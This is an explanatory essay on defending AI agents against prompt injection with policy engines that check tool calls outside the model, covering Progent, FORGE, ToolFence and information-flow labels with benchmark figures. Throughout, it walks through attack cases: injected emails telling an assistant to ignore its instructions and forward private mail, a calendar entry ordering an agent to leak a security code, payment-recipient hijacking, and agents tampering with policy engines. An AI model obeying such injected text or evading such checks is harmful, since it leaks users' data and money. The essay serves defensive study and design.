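# Application-specific security policies as a defence against prompt injection in AI agents

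## What is prompt injection, and why check an agent's actions outside the model?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker writes instructions into text that the model will process, such as an email, a web page or a file, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. The attack matters most for AI agents, programs in which a language model can search mailboxes, edit files, send messages or move money. Besides producing bad text, as a hijacked chatbot would, a hijacked agent can send a company's documents to a stranger.

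Developers who use one family of defences assume that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions. They place ordinary code, called a policy engine, between the model and the outside world. The policy engine checks each action the model requests against a set of rules, called the policy, and allows or blocks it. A policy is application-specific when its rules refer to the tools, data and permitted recipients of one application or task.

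### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, developers give it tools, which are functions such as `search_emails` or `send_email` that ordinary software runs. Each query to the model includes a description of the tools and their parameters. The model replies either with an answer in plain language or with a tool call, a structured request to run one of the functions with named arguments. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the surrounding application controls whether the call is run.

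An agent repeats this step many times. It keeps a conversation history in which each message has a role: "system" for the developer's guidance, "user" for the task, "assistant" for the model's own output and "tool" for results. The agent sends the history to the model, runs the tool call the model returns, adds the result to the history and queries the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, ends when the model writes a final answer.

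Costa and colleagues illustrate the danger with an office assistant. A user asks it to summarise recent emails on Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. Normally, the model first requests `search_emails` with the project's name. The agent runs the search and appends the emails to the history. The model then writes a summary and requests `send_email` with the manager's address as the recipient and the summary as the body. The agent sends the email, and the model reports that it has finished.

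Suppose an outsider has sent the user an email that tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to the outsider's address. The search returns this email along with the others. If the model obeys, it next calls `send_email` with the outsider's address and the text of a private message. The tool exists and the arguments have the right types, so an agent without a policy engine runs the call as it would have run the legitimate one.

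Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive through data that the agent fetches, not from its user. The outsider needs only an email address, not access to the user's account, and does not have to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a similar inbox example and notes that, if the attack works, one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. Besides theft, an attacker can run up the operator's bill by making the agent take extra turns or call expensive tools.

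### Why the model cannot separate instructions from data

The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), he traces both attacks to the same mistake of joining trusted and untrusted text into one stream.

Programs use SQL to query databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a command such as `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '...'`. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL ends the name early, and the database runs the rest as a command. Parameterised queries solved this problem. The program first sends the database the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database fixes the command's structure. The database then fills in the visitor's text, which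 it can treat only as a value, whatever the text contains. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues draw the lesson that fixing the command's structure worked where attempts to recognise malicious input had failed.

Placeholders work in a database because SQL has a formal grammar, which lets the parser tell commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. The agent flattens the conversation history, including its role labels, into a single string before the model processes it, so the marker that identifies a passage as a tool result is just more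 text in the input. Training can teach a model to give that marker a lot of weight, but this doesn't guarantee the separation that a parser provides. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produced a usable separation.

Narisetty and colleagues and David C disagree about how far the SQL comparison helps. Narisetty and colleagues treat prompt injection as the newest member of an old family of flaws. David C calls the comparison dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a complete fix that may never arrive, and prefers the older notion of a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view a language model is "inherently confusable" and designers can only limit the damage.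 Both articles recommend deterministic safeguards outside the model, so their practical advice is nearly the same.

### Who is trusted, and what the attacker can do

A threat model sets out which parts of a system its designers trust and what they assume an attacker can do. Most research on agents uses the same one, in which the user's request, the system message and the tools' code and descriptions are trusted. Whatever the agent fetches is untrusted unless the designers have a reason to trust its source. This includes web pages, documents, emails, the output of other agents and memory saved from earlier sessions. Trust is separate from secrecy. In an example from Costa and colleagues, data from a corporate database is confidential and trusted, while data from the public web is public and untrusted.

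The attacker controls at least one untrusted source and can observe the effects of some tool calls. Narisetty and colleagues add that the attacker knows how the agent works, including its defence, and can keep rewriting the injection until it works. The attacker cannot change the model's weights or the policy engine. In the Project X case, the outsider may know that the assistant can write only to the manager, but knowing this should not help the attack.

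The assumption about users is the weakest one here, since a user can paste in a passage from a hostile website without noticing what it contains. Harmful tool calls can also happen without an attacker. Costa and colleagues note that models misread requests and make needless calls even when all the data is trustworthy. A policy engine can stop some of those calls too, because its rules apply regardless of why the model made the call.

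### Defences inside the model

Most defences try to stop the model from being fooled. Developers train it to ignore instructions in fetched text, mark that text with special delimiters, or add a detector, often a second model, that scans for injections. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues classify detectors separately, as part of the system around the model, but find that they can be fooled too. When the detector is a model, an attacker must deceive two models instead of one, which is harder but still possible.

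Willison objects that a 99% detection rate, though good in most of machine learning, is useless in security, because attackers look for the attacks that the detector misses and then use them repeatedly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) describes how attacks adapted to each of twelve published defences of this kind defeated them all, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

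Models have improved a lot since then. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, maintains a benchmark of about 1,800 injections from public competitions, chosen because they worked against several models. Anthropic reports that on this benchmark, an attacker with fifteen attempts at a scenario succeeds against Claude Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests with an automated attacker, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections.

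The results are different when the attacker can practise. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios and then ran it on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The newest version of Shade succeeded in more than half of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Detectors that scan tool results cut the share of successful attempts to 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

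| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | Newest Shade attacker, share of attempts | The same with detectors | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 56.87% | 12.80% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 90.93% | 18.21% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 86.87% | 34.09% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | – | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | – | – | OpenAI |

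Anthropic rightly calls the Shade test highly permissive, since few real attackers can rehearse on the exact deployment they mean to attack. A cybersecurity filter diverted about 64% of the requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks came through that model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is an impressive result for Fable 5.1, but it is less reassuring for users, because the filter can also divert their requests. Anthropic also tested browser agents with detectors and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, though the testers had first developed the attacks against an older model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

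The argument for a check outside the model now rests on how widely these attack success rates vary, rather than on models obeying most injections they meet. The measured rate for a single product ranges from a fraction of a percent to more than half, depending on who attacks it and how much practice they have had, and no amount of training guarantees a maximum.

### Checking the action instead of the text

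A policy engine checks each tool call the model produces before the agent runs it. For the Project X task, a policy could allow `search_emails`, and allow `send_email` only if the recipient is the manager's address. If the outsider's email still causes the model to request `send_email` with the outsider's address, the engine blocks the call because the address does not match the manager's. Other rules can depend on where data came from, which requires the agent to label data with its source.

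Manipulating the model is no longer enough, because the attacker now has to do the damage through actions that the policy allows. This is sometimes possible. The planted email could distort the summary that goes to the manager, and a rule about recipients would not catch it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in a similar assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot redirect that message, but it can change its contents.

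The idea is about fifty years old. In 1972 J. P. Anderson, in a study for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a computer's resources against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues use its three requirements as a checklist for agents:

- **The monitor must check every access.** If the assistant can also run shell commands, it can send data over the network without calling `send_email`, and a rule on that tool protects nothing.
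- **Nobody under its control may tamper with it.** Neither the model nor the text it processes may change the rules or switch off the engine.
- **It must be small enough to verify.** A few hundred lines of ordinary code can meet this standard. A language model acting as judge cannot, and a policy that a language model wrote puts it under strain.

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder added two principles for writing the rules. Under least privilege, each component gets only the rights its job requires. The Project X assistant needs to search mail and write to one person, so it should not be able to delete messages. Under fail-safe defaults, the engine blocks any action that no rule allows, so the policy writer does not have to foresee attacks. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an injection endlessly. A policy writer who lists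 the few permitted recipients does not have to anticipate any wording.

### What makes a policy application-specific

A single policy for every agent can block legitimate tasks. David C quotes a candidate for such a policy from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent that reads mail from strangers would then have only the powers its owner would give a stranger. The rule is simple and safe, but taken literally it forbids the Project X task, because a stranger has no right to send mail from the user's account to the user's manager. Allowing the task requires knowing that this recipient is acceptable for this purpose, and that knowledge is specific to the application.

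The same tool can need opposite rules in different agents. The Project X assistant handles internal business, so its policy should allow `send_email` to the manager and block it for anyone outside the company. A support agent that answers questions from the public has to write to outsiders, so its policy should allow `send_email` to the customer who opened the request. It should block internal recipients, because a hostile customer could use the agent to send employees a convincing fraudulent message from a company address.

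Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering how agents are designed. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while agents and their defences depend on the current kind of language model, so they ask which restricted agents would still be useful. Their ten case studies, which include an email assistant, a customer service chatbot and a tool for screening job applications, end up with different restrictions because the applications have different tasks and different possible attackers.

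### How researchers measure a defence: AgentDojo

A test of a security policy has to measure both protection and usefulness, because a policy that blocked every tool call would stop every attack but be useless. Much of the evidence about policies comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures both in four simulated applications: an office workspace with email and a calendar, a Slack-style messaging service, a bank and a travel service. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which combines a user task with a goal that researchers inject into the data the tools return.

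Narisetty and colleagues describe one such case. The user asks how many appointments they have on 15 May and for a summary of each. The description of one calendar event contains instructions for the agent to forward a Facebook security code to an outside address and then delete the email that contained the code. The benchmark records whether the agent answered the user's question correctly and whether it carried out the injected goal. Over many cases, these records give the task completion rate, which many papers call utility, and the attack success rate.

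Both rates need to be compared with those of the same agent without a defence. The small model that Narisetty and colleagues tested followed none of the injections in their sample of workspace tasks even when undefended, so a policy could have been credited with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. AgentDojo's standard injections are also fixed in advance, whereas the attacker in the threat model knows the defence and adapts to it. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences that had looked strong in fixed tests of this kind.

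## What can a rule about a single tool call say, and how is it checked?

A rule about a single tool call can name the tool and set conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. Ordinary code can check such a rule reliably because the tool's name and arguments arrive as separate, typed fields, unlike the free text that the model reads. Progent, a policy engine from UC Berkeley and two other universities, is a good example because its rules are simple and its checking procedure fits in a few lines.

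### Progent's rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy language in which each rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool. A rule applies only when the call's arguments meet all its conditions. A condition can compare numbers or strings, test whether a value is on a list, check the length of a list or match text against a pattern. Each rule also has a fallback, which determines whether the engine stops the agent, asks the user or returns an error message to the model when a call is blocked.

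A policy for the Project X task could look like this:

```
allow  search_emails  when { query == "Project X" }
forbid send_email     when { 1 < recipients.length }
                      fallback "Send the summary to one person only."
allow  send_email     when { recipients[0] == "manager@firm.example" }
```

The user wrote only "my manager", so whoever writes the policy has to look up the address in a source the attacker cannot edit, such as the company directory.

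When the model requests a tool call, Progent checks the call's arguments against its rules for that tool one at a time, starting with the forbid rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome. If it is an allow rule, Progent runs the call unchanged. If it is a forbid rule, Progent carries out the rule's fallback instead. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call and uses a default fallback.

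Suppose the model requests `send_email` with the manager's address as the only recipient and the summary as the body. The forbid rule does not apply because there is only one recipient. The allow rule applies, so the email is sent. If the outsider's email causes the model to request `send_email` with the outsider's address instead, neither rule applies, so the engine blocks the call.

A subtler injection could lead the agent to try to email the manager with the outsider as a second recipient. The allow rule would accept this call, since it checks only the first address, but the engine reaches the forbid rule first and blocks it. Conditions restrict only the arguments they mention, so if `send_email` also has a `cc` field, the policy above lets the outsider receive a copy. A loose pattern can leave a similar gap. For example, one that accepts any address containing `@firm.example` also accepts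 `eve@firm.example.attacker.net`.

By default, when Progent blocks a tool call, it returns an error message with the reason, a suggestion to try other tools or arguments, and the user's original request. The model can then go back to its task. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to work through a to-do list, which includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks the forwarding, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

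### Fixed rules above task rules

An organisation may want some rules to hold whatever the user asks for. For example, its security team might forbid all email to addresses outside the company. In Progent, people write these fixed rules by hand, and the engine checks each tool call against them first. If a fixed rule allows or forbids the call, that decision is final. Otherwise, the engine checks the rules for the current task.

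This protects the organisation from mistakes in the task rules, which in Progent usually come from a language model. If the model mistakenly allows `send_email` to any address, the engine still blocks the outsider's message, because it applies the company's prohibition first and never reaches the model's rule. More layers can be added in the same way, with the organisation's rules taking priority over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's.

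Lower layers cannot override a permission in the upper layer, just as they cannot override a prohibition. If the organisation allows `search_emails` for every task, the Project X policy cannot limit searches to that project. An organisation that wants task rules to tighten access should therefore write mostly prohibitions in its own layer.

Shi and colleagues overstate the guarantee when they claim that the two layers together allow only calls that the upper layer alone would allow. By their definition, the upper layer alone blocks every call it does not mention, but a task rule can allow such a call. Their procedure does guarantee that no task rule can permit a call the upper layer explicitly forbids, which is the property an organisation needs.

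### Rules that depend on earlier actions

A call's arguments alone do not always show whether it is safe. An email to a supplier may be harmless at the start of a session but may leak data after the agent has opened a confidential file. The engine needs a record of what the agent has done to tell these cases apart.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which keeps this record as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is an event, linked to any later event it may have influenced. Since the model reads the whole conversation before replying, FORGE links every message in the history to the reply. This overstates some influences, so FORGE may block harmless calls, but leaving out a real influence would be worse because FORGE would then check the rules without it.

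The rules are in Datalog, a database language in which each rule derives new facts from known ones. One of them reads:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Under this rule, FORGE blocks an action that sends something to an outsider and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Other rules establish these two dependencies by following the links backwards. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends, directly or indirectly, on a tainted event.

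In the Project X session, the outsider's email taints everything the model does after the search. The summary can still go to the manager, who is not an outsider, but FORGE blocks a private message to the outsider if the policy lists the mailbox as sensitive. Like Progent, FORGE gives prohibitions priority over permissions, but whoever deploys it chooses what happens when neither applies. Datalog always produces a decision from a finite set of facts, and in tests with up to 32 agents running at once, the median check took less than a millisecond.

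Rules over a graph can also require steps to happen in the right order. Palumbo and colleagues let a coding agent publish its changes with `git push` only if security scans had passed after every recent edit. In one session, the agent wrote a search page that was open to SQL injection. FORGE blocked the push and told the agent to run the missing scan. The scanner found the flaw, the agent switched to a parameterised query, and the push went through once the scans had passed. FORGE would have let through any flaw the scanner missed.

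Agents can usually still complete a task after a call is blocked. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, using three models. There was no attacker, so FORGE was stopping the models' own mistakes, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify or adding bags nobody had requested. In the airline tasks, FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of 600 trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68. The overall completion rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with FORGE in both.

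A simpler approach is to let each policy store its own variables, as Omnigent does. Omnigent is an open-source program that runs existing agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, under a shared set of controls. *Contextual Policies in Omnigent*, by Zaharia, Nasi and colleagues, describes a policy as a function that receives its stored variables and the agent's next event. The function returns any changes to the variables and a decision to allow the event, deny it, alter it or ask the user.

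One built-in policy lets an agent edit only the Google documents it created in the current session. Once the agent opens a confidential document, the policy tightens and allows writing only to confidential documents. The agent then can't edit even a non-confidential file it created earlier, since confidential text could leak into it. A fixed list of permitted tools could not express this policy, because the tool is the same in every case.

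Another policy adds points to a risk score as the agent searches the web or reads sensitive files. When the score reaches a threshold, the agent needs the user's approval to send email. A score is better suited to risk that builds up slowly than to a single theft. The Project X attack needs only one search and one email, so a high threshold would let it through. Omnigent is still in alpha, and Zaharia and colleagues describe how its policies behave but do not test them against attacks.

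Omnigent's functions can easily count emails or add up spending. Datalog has no built-in support for time, so limiting how often an agent may act takes extra work in FORGE. But policy writers can search Datalog rules for contradictions before deploying them, which is much harder with arbitrary code.

### In the agent's code or in a proxy

Rules protect an agent only if its tool calls cannot bypass the engine. Progent can run the check in two places. In library mode, the agent's developer wraps the tools in Progent's checking code, which takes a few extra lines. In proxy mode, the user leaves the agent unchanged and redirects its connections to a proxy, a separate program that sits between the agent and both its language model and its tool servers. These servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools.

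The proxy is convenient for people who cannot change the agent's code, but it misses built-in tools that do not use MCP. In a coding agent, these may include the tools that edit files and run shell commands, which can send data out without `send_email`. Library mode can cover built-in tools too if the developer wraps them.

FORGE inserts its checks into the functions that agent frameworks use to run tools, and into two popular Python libraries for web requests. It therefore catches a tool that contacts a website directly, but misses code that opens a raw network connection. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that developers embed in their own applications. The runtime sends local tools, plugins, outside tool servers and helper agents through one permission check to try to avoid gaps like this in coverage. The paper offers no formal guarantee that this makes an agent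 safe.

An agent with powerful tools may also be able to tamper with the policy engine. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy never permits an action that could alter the policy or interfere with FORGE. This is hard to guarantee when the agent has an unrestricted shell, particularly if the check runs inside the agent's program.

### The right tool with the wrong argument

An engine that checks every call can still approve a harmful one. The Project X policy can name the recipient in advance because the user has only one manager. Suppose instead that a user asks an agent to pay a bill in a file. The policy has to allow `send_money`, but nobody knows the account number until the agent opens the file. If the rule allows any recipient, an injection in another message can supply the attacker's account number, and the engine cannot distinguish that payment from the legitimate one.

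*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's 629 security cases by the tools each attack needs. In 524 cases, the attack needs a tool that the user's task does not, so a good list of permitted tools could stop it. In 85 cases, 42 of them in the banking application, the attack uses only tools that the task also needs and changes an argument, which the paper calls within-tool hijacking. The other 20 cases fit neither group.

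Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent's proxy checks the value of an argument but not where the value came from. The origin is hard to determine because a program with access only to the inputs and outputs of tools cannot observe the model turning untrusted text into an argument. But it can compare the argument with text from trusted sources.

FORGE can make this comparison for destinations. One of its policies lets an agent that has read untrusted text send data or money only to a destination that appears in the user's request, the operator's records or another trusted source. Palumbo and colleagues tested this policy on AgentDojo with a GPT-4o agent that received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. The policy cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the completion rate for tasks without an attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter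 policy, which blocked every consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text, the agent completed only 33.2% of those tasks.

ToolFence can also accept a value from an untrusted document, as long as the user pointed the agent to that document. Before the agent reads any outside data, a separate language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool and usually limits how often the agent may use it. It also places every argument in one of three groups:

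- A fixed argument must equal a value from the user's request or a trusted record.
- A derived argument must match what a particular tool returned earlier in the session.
- A free argument can have any value.

For the bill, the recipient would have to come from the file, and the agent could pay only once. Ordinary code checks each call against these permissions. If the agent needs a permission not on the list, another language model decides whether to grant it.

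On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ToolFence with any of four models, while 15.5% to 26.4% of attacks succeeded without a defence. With ToolFence, the task completion rate without attacks fell by only about two percentage points. To find out which part of ToolFence stopped the attacks, Li and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and tested Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, a benchmark that plants malicious text in tool results and in the agent's saved memory.

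| Version | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without new permissions during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% |

Checking the arguments provides much of the protection and barely reduces the useful work the agent does. Granting new permissions helps the agent complete its tasks. Without it, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no defence.

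ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread an injection over several records that the agent reads in turn. Between 20.1% and 38.3% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Li and colleagues explain that the planted records can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, so the reviewing model sometimes grants too much. They did not adapt any of their test attacks to ToolFence.

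Checking that a value matches its source does not help if the source contains the attacker's value. If the attacker can edit the bill, the attacker's account number passes the check. In one banking task, ToolFence let payments through because the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

Message bodies are even harder to check. A summary is new text, so the engine has no earlier value to compare it with and has to leave it unrestricted. FORGE does, however, allow a rule to call a language model that reads the text. Palumbo and colleagues used such a rule in a personal assistant that tells a user's manager when the user is available. FORGE blocked the assistant's first reply, which mentioned doctor's appointments and stress over a failed client pitch, and asked for times only. The second reply contained only times. Palumbo and colleagues concede that a cleverly worded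 reply could fool the model. Such a rule therefore has the same weakness as the detectors that policy engines were meant to replace.

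## How can a rule depend on where data came from?

A policy engine can tell an attacker's account number from a genuine one only if it knows who could have influenced the number. Information-flow control is the standard way to track this. The agent's software attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and checks the labels before each action. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976, and engineers have since used the method to find privacy leaks in phone apps and security holes in websites. Costa and colleagues adapted it for agents in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft.

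### Labels and how they combine

An integrity label records whether data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Costa and colleagues order these labels as T ⊑ U, meaning that U is more restrictive. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the *join* (⊔) of their labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Since T ⊔ U = U, a report that contains one untrusted sentence is labelled untrusted.

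A confidentiality label records who may read the data. Two levels, public and secret, are enough for simple cases, but an office has to distinguish between people, so the label can be a set of permitted readers. Someone may read a combined text only if they may read every part of it, so the join is the intersection of the two sets. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both:

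```
{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}
```

A label that allows fewer readers is more restrictive. An integrity label can also be a set, listing everyone who may have written the data. Joining two of these labels produces a larger set, because any of the writers may have contributed to the result.

A full label is a pair. Joining (T, {A, B, C}) with (U, {B, C, D}) gives (U, {B, C}).

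Some of these labels already exist. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) cites corporate mail servers that mark outside messages as external, and the document classifications in Google Workspace and Microsoft SharePoint. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients. All the guarantees below assume that the labels are correct, which somebody has to check separately.

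### The labelled agent loop

With labels added, the agent loop works like this:

1. The user's request and the system message normally start as trusted and public, and so does the conversation.
2. The model requests a tool call, such as `search_emails`. The call inherits the conversation's label, and the engine checks it against the policy.
3. The tool returns data with labels, either one for the whole result or one for each field.
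4. The agent adds the result to the conversation, whose new label is the join of its old label and the result's.
5. The agent queries the model again. The reply gets the label of everything the model has just read.
6. If the reply is another tool call, the choice of tool and every argument inherit that label, and the engine checks the call before the agent runs it.

Like FORGE, this loop treats everything in the conversation as a possible influence on the reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that tracking labels more precisely through a model is an open problem.

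Tools have to preserve labels as well. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with one tool that sends messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. The agent could send a secret to the user's own account and read it back without its label. FIDES prevents this by labelling whatever a tool writes to storage and including that label when a tool later reads the data.

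Shell commands are harder to label because software cannot reliably predict what a command will do from its text. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which servers it contacts. It combines the labels of these inputs with the conversation's label and stores the result with every file the command changes, so that the label survives into later sessions. It checks file changes before applying them and network requests before sending them. FLOWSH sometimes labels too much, because it counts an opened file as read even if the command never reads it, and because a file the command reads at the end affects the labels of files it wrote earlier.

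### Two basic policies

Costa and colleagues propose two policies for tool calls. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call them "trusted action" and "permitted flow":

```
trusted action:   integrity(ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ_1 ⊔ ... ⊔ ℓ_n) = T
permitted flow:   R ⊆ readers(ℓ_d)
```

Here ℓ_f is the label of the decision to call tool f, ℓ_1 to ℓ_n are the labels of its arguments, ℓ_d is the label of the data being sent, and R is the set of recipients. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted could have influenced the choice of tool or its arguments. The permitted-flow policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

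The trusted-action policy by itself stops an injection from causing a consequential action, because any conversation that contains the injection is untrusted. But it does not protect secrets from the model's own mistakes. In a conversation with only trusted data, the model could attach the wrong confidential file to a client's email, and the engine would allow the email. Costa and colleagues argue that one can assume such disclosures are intentional. That assumption is optimistic, because they also observe that models make mistakes even on trustworthy data.

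If the engine enforces only the permitted-flow policy, data can reach only people who are allowed to read it, so an attacker cannot use an injection to steal a document. The injection might still make the agent delete a document or send a colleague a fraudulent link.

When the engine requires both policies, the agent can send an email only if nothing untrusted influenced it and every recipient may read its contents. Accepting either policy is looser, because the agent may then send data to someone who isn't permitted to read it, but only if nothing untrusted could have influenced that decision. This property is known as robust declassification. Kolluri and colleagues require a trusted action for consequential tools, but accept either policy for tools that send data out.

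### What one untrusted email does

Suppose the search in the Project X task returns the outsider's email and two emails from colleagues, who both copied in the manager. The company treats staff emails as trusted and readable by their senders and recipients, and treats outside emails as untrusted and public. After the search, the conversation is untrusted, and its permitted readers are the user and the manager.

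The table shows how the engine handles the summary and the attack. For comparison, the last column covers a separate session with no untrusted data, in which the user asks the agent to send a confidential file to an outside lawyer who is not among the file's readers.

| Policy for `send_email` | Summary to the manager | Private message to the outsider | Confidential file to the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
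| Trusted action | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| Permitted flow | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Both | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Either | allowed | blocked | allowed |

Under the trusted-action policy, the outsider's email causes the engine to block the message the user asked for. The conversation's label can only become more restrictive, so if the user next asks the agent to book a meeting or pay an invoice, the engine blocks that too. An email with no injection, such as a newsletter that happened to mention Project X, would have the same effect.

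Accepting either policy lets the summary through, but only because of how the company labels outside mail. If the company inferred readers from the addresses on each message, only the user and the outsider could read the outsider's email. The user would then be the conversation's only reader, and the engine would block the summary under all four policies.

Costa and colleagues measured this over-blocking on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using variants and combinations of the two policies. No attack succeeded against the plain labelled loop, once they had discounted cases that the benchmark misjudged. The share of tasks it completed without an attack fell sharply in three of the four applications:

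| Application | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |

The travel tasks were an exception because many of their tools are allowed to run in an untrusted conversation as long as no confidential data leaks. The labels also suited the test unusually well because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's injections used it. Someone deploying a real agent can't label fields this way because they don't know the attacks in advance.

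FIDES itself avoids much of this loss by hiding untrusted text in variables that the planner does not read.

### What the labels guarantee

Costa and colleagues prove that the labelled loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take the actions an agent performed in one session and call their combined effect on stored data g. Now apply exactly the same actions to two versions of the data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets. Explicit secrecy requires the public data to come out the same both times:

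```
if d₁ =_L d₂, then g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)
```

The symbol =_L means "has the same public part as". An agent that copies a secret salary onto a public web page violates explicit secrecy, because a different salary would produce a different page.

This definition keeps the actions fixed, so it ignores what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose a user tells an agent to refresh a supplier's price list only if a confidential email approves a purchase, and the refresh tool takes no arguments. The request contains nothing from the email, but the supplier can still infer from receiving it that the purchase was approved. The definition also excludes leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

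Non-interference, a stronger property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, also rules out leaks through the agent's choices. It requires the public outcome to be the same whatever the secrets are, even when the secrets would change the agent's decisions. According to Costa and colleagues, enforcing it would essentially mean blocking every tool that may write public data once the agent has called any tool that may read secrets. An assistant that had opened the user's mailbox could no longer post a public notice, even one the user had dictated word for word. Web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data on Android phones, enforce only explicit secrecy for the same reason.

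An agent that plans ahead can prevent some of these leaks. *SPA* (2026) describes a verifier that goes through the agent's plan in order and gives each step the join of its inputs' labels. A step inside a branch or loop also gets the label of the data that decides whether it runs. Refreshing the price list would therefore count as secret, and the verifier would reject it if the supplier was not allowed to receive secret data. This requires a plan with visible branches, which the ordinary agent loop does not produce.

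### Labelling only the data that mattered

The outsider's email contributes nothing to a good summary of Project X, so a less cautious system could ignore it when labelling the summary. Siddiqui and colleagues developed a method for doing this. After the model answers, the system removes the documents with more restrictive labels and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes under the model. If the drop is within a set tolerance, the system discards the original answer, runs the model again on the remaining documents and gives the new answer their more permissive label.

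In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A web search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives about 8 million. The model can answer from the trusted page alone, so the answer can count as trusted.

The method is safe because it runs the model again without the removed documents. If the system misjudges which documents mattered, the second answer may be worse, but none of its text can come from the removed documents. A document can still influence whether the system removes it, so that decision is another small leak.

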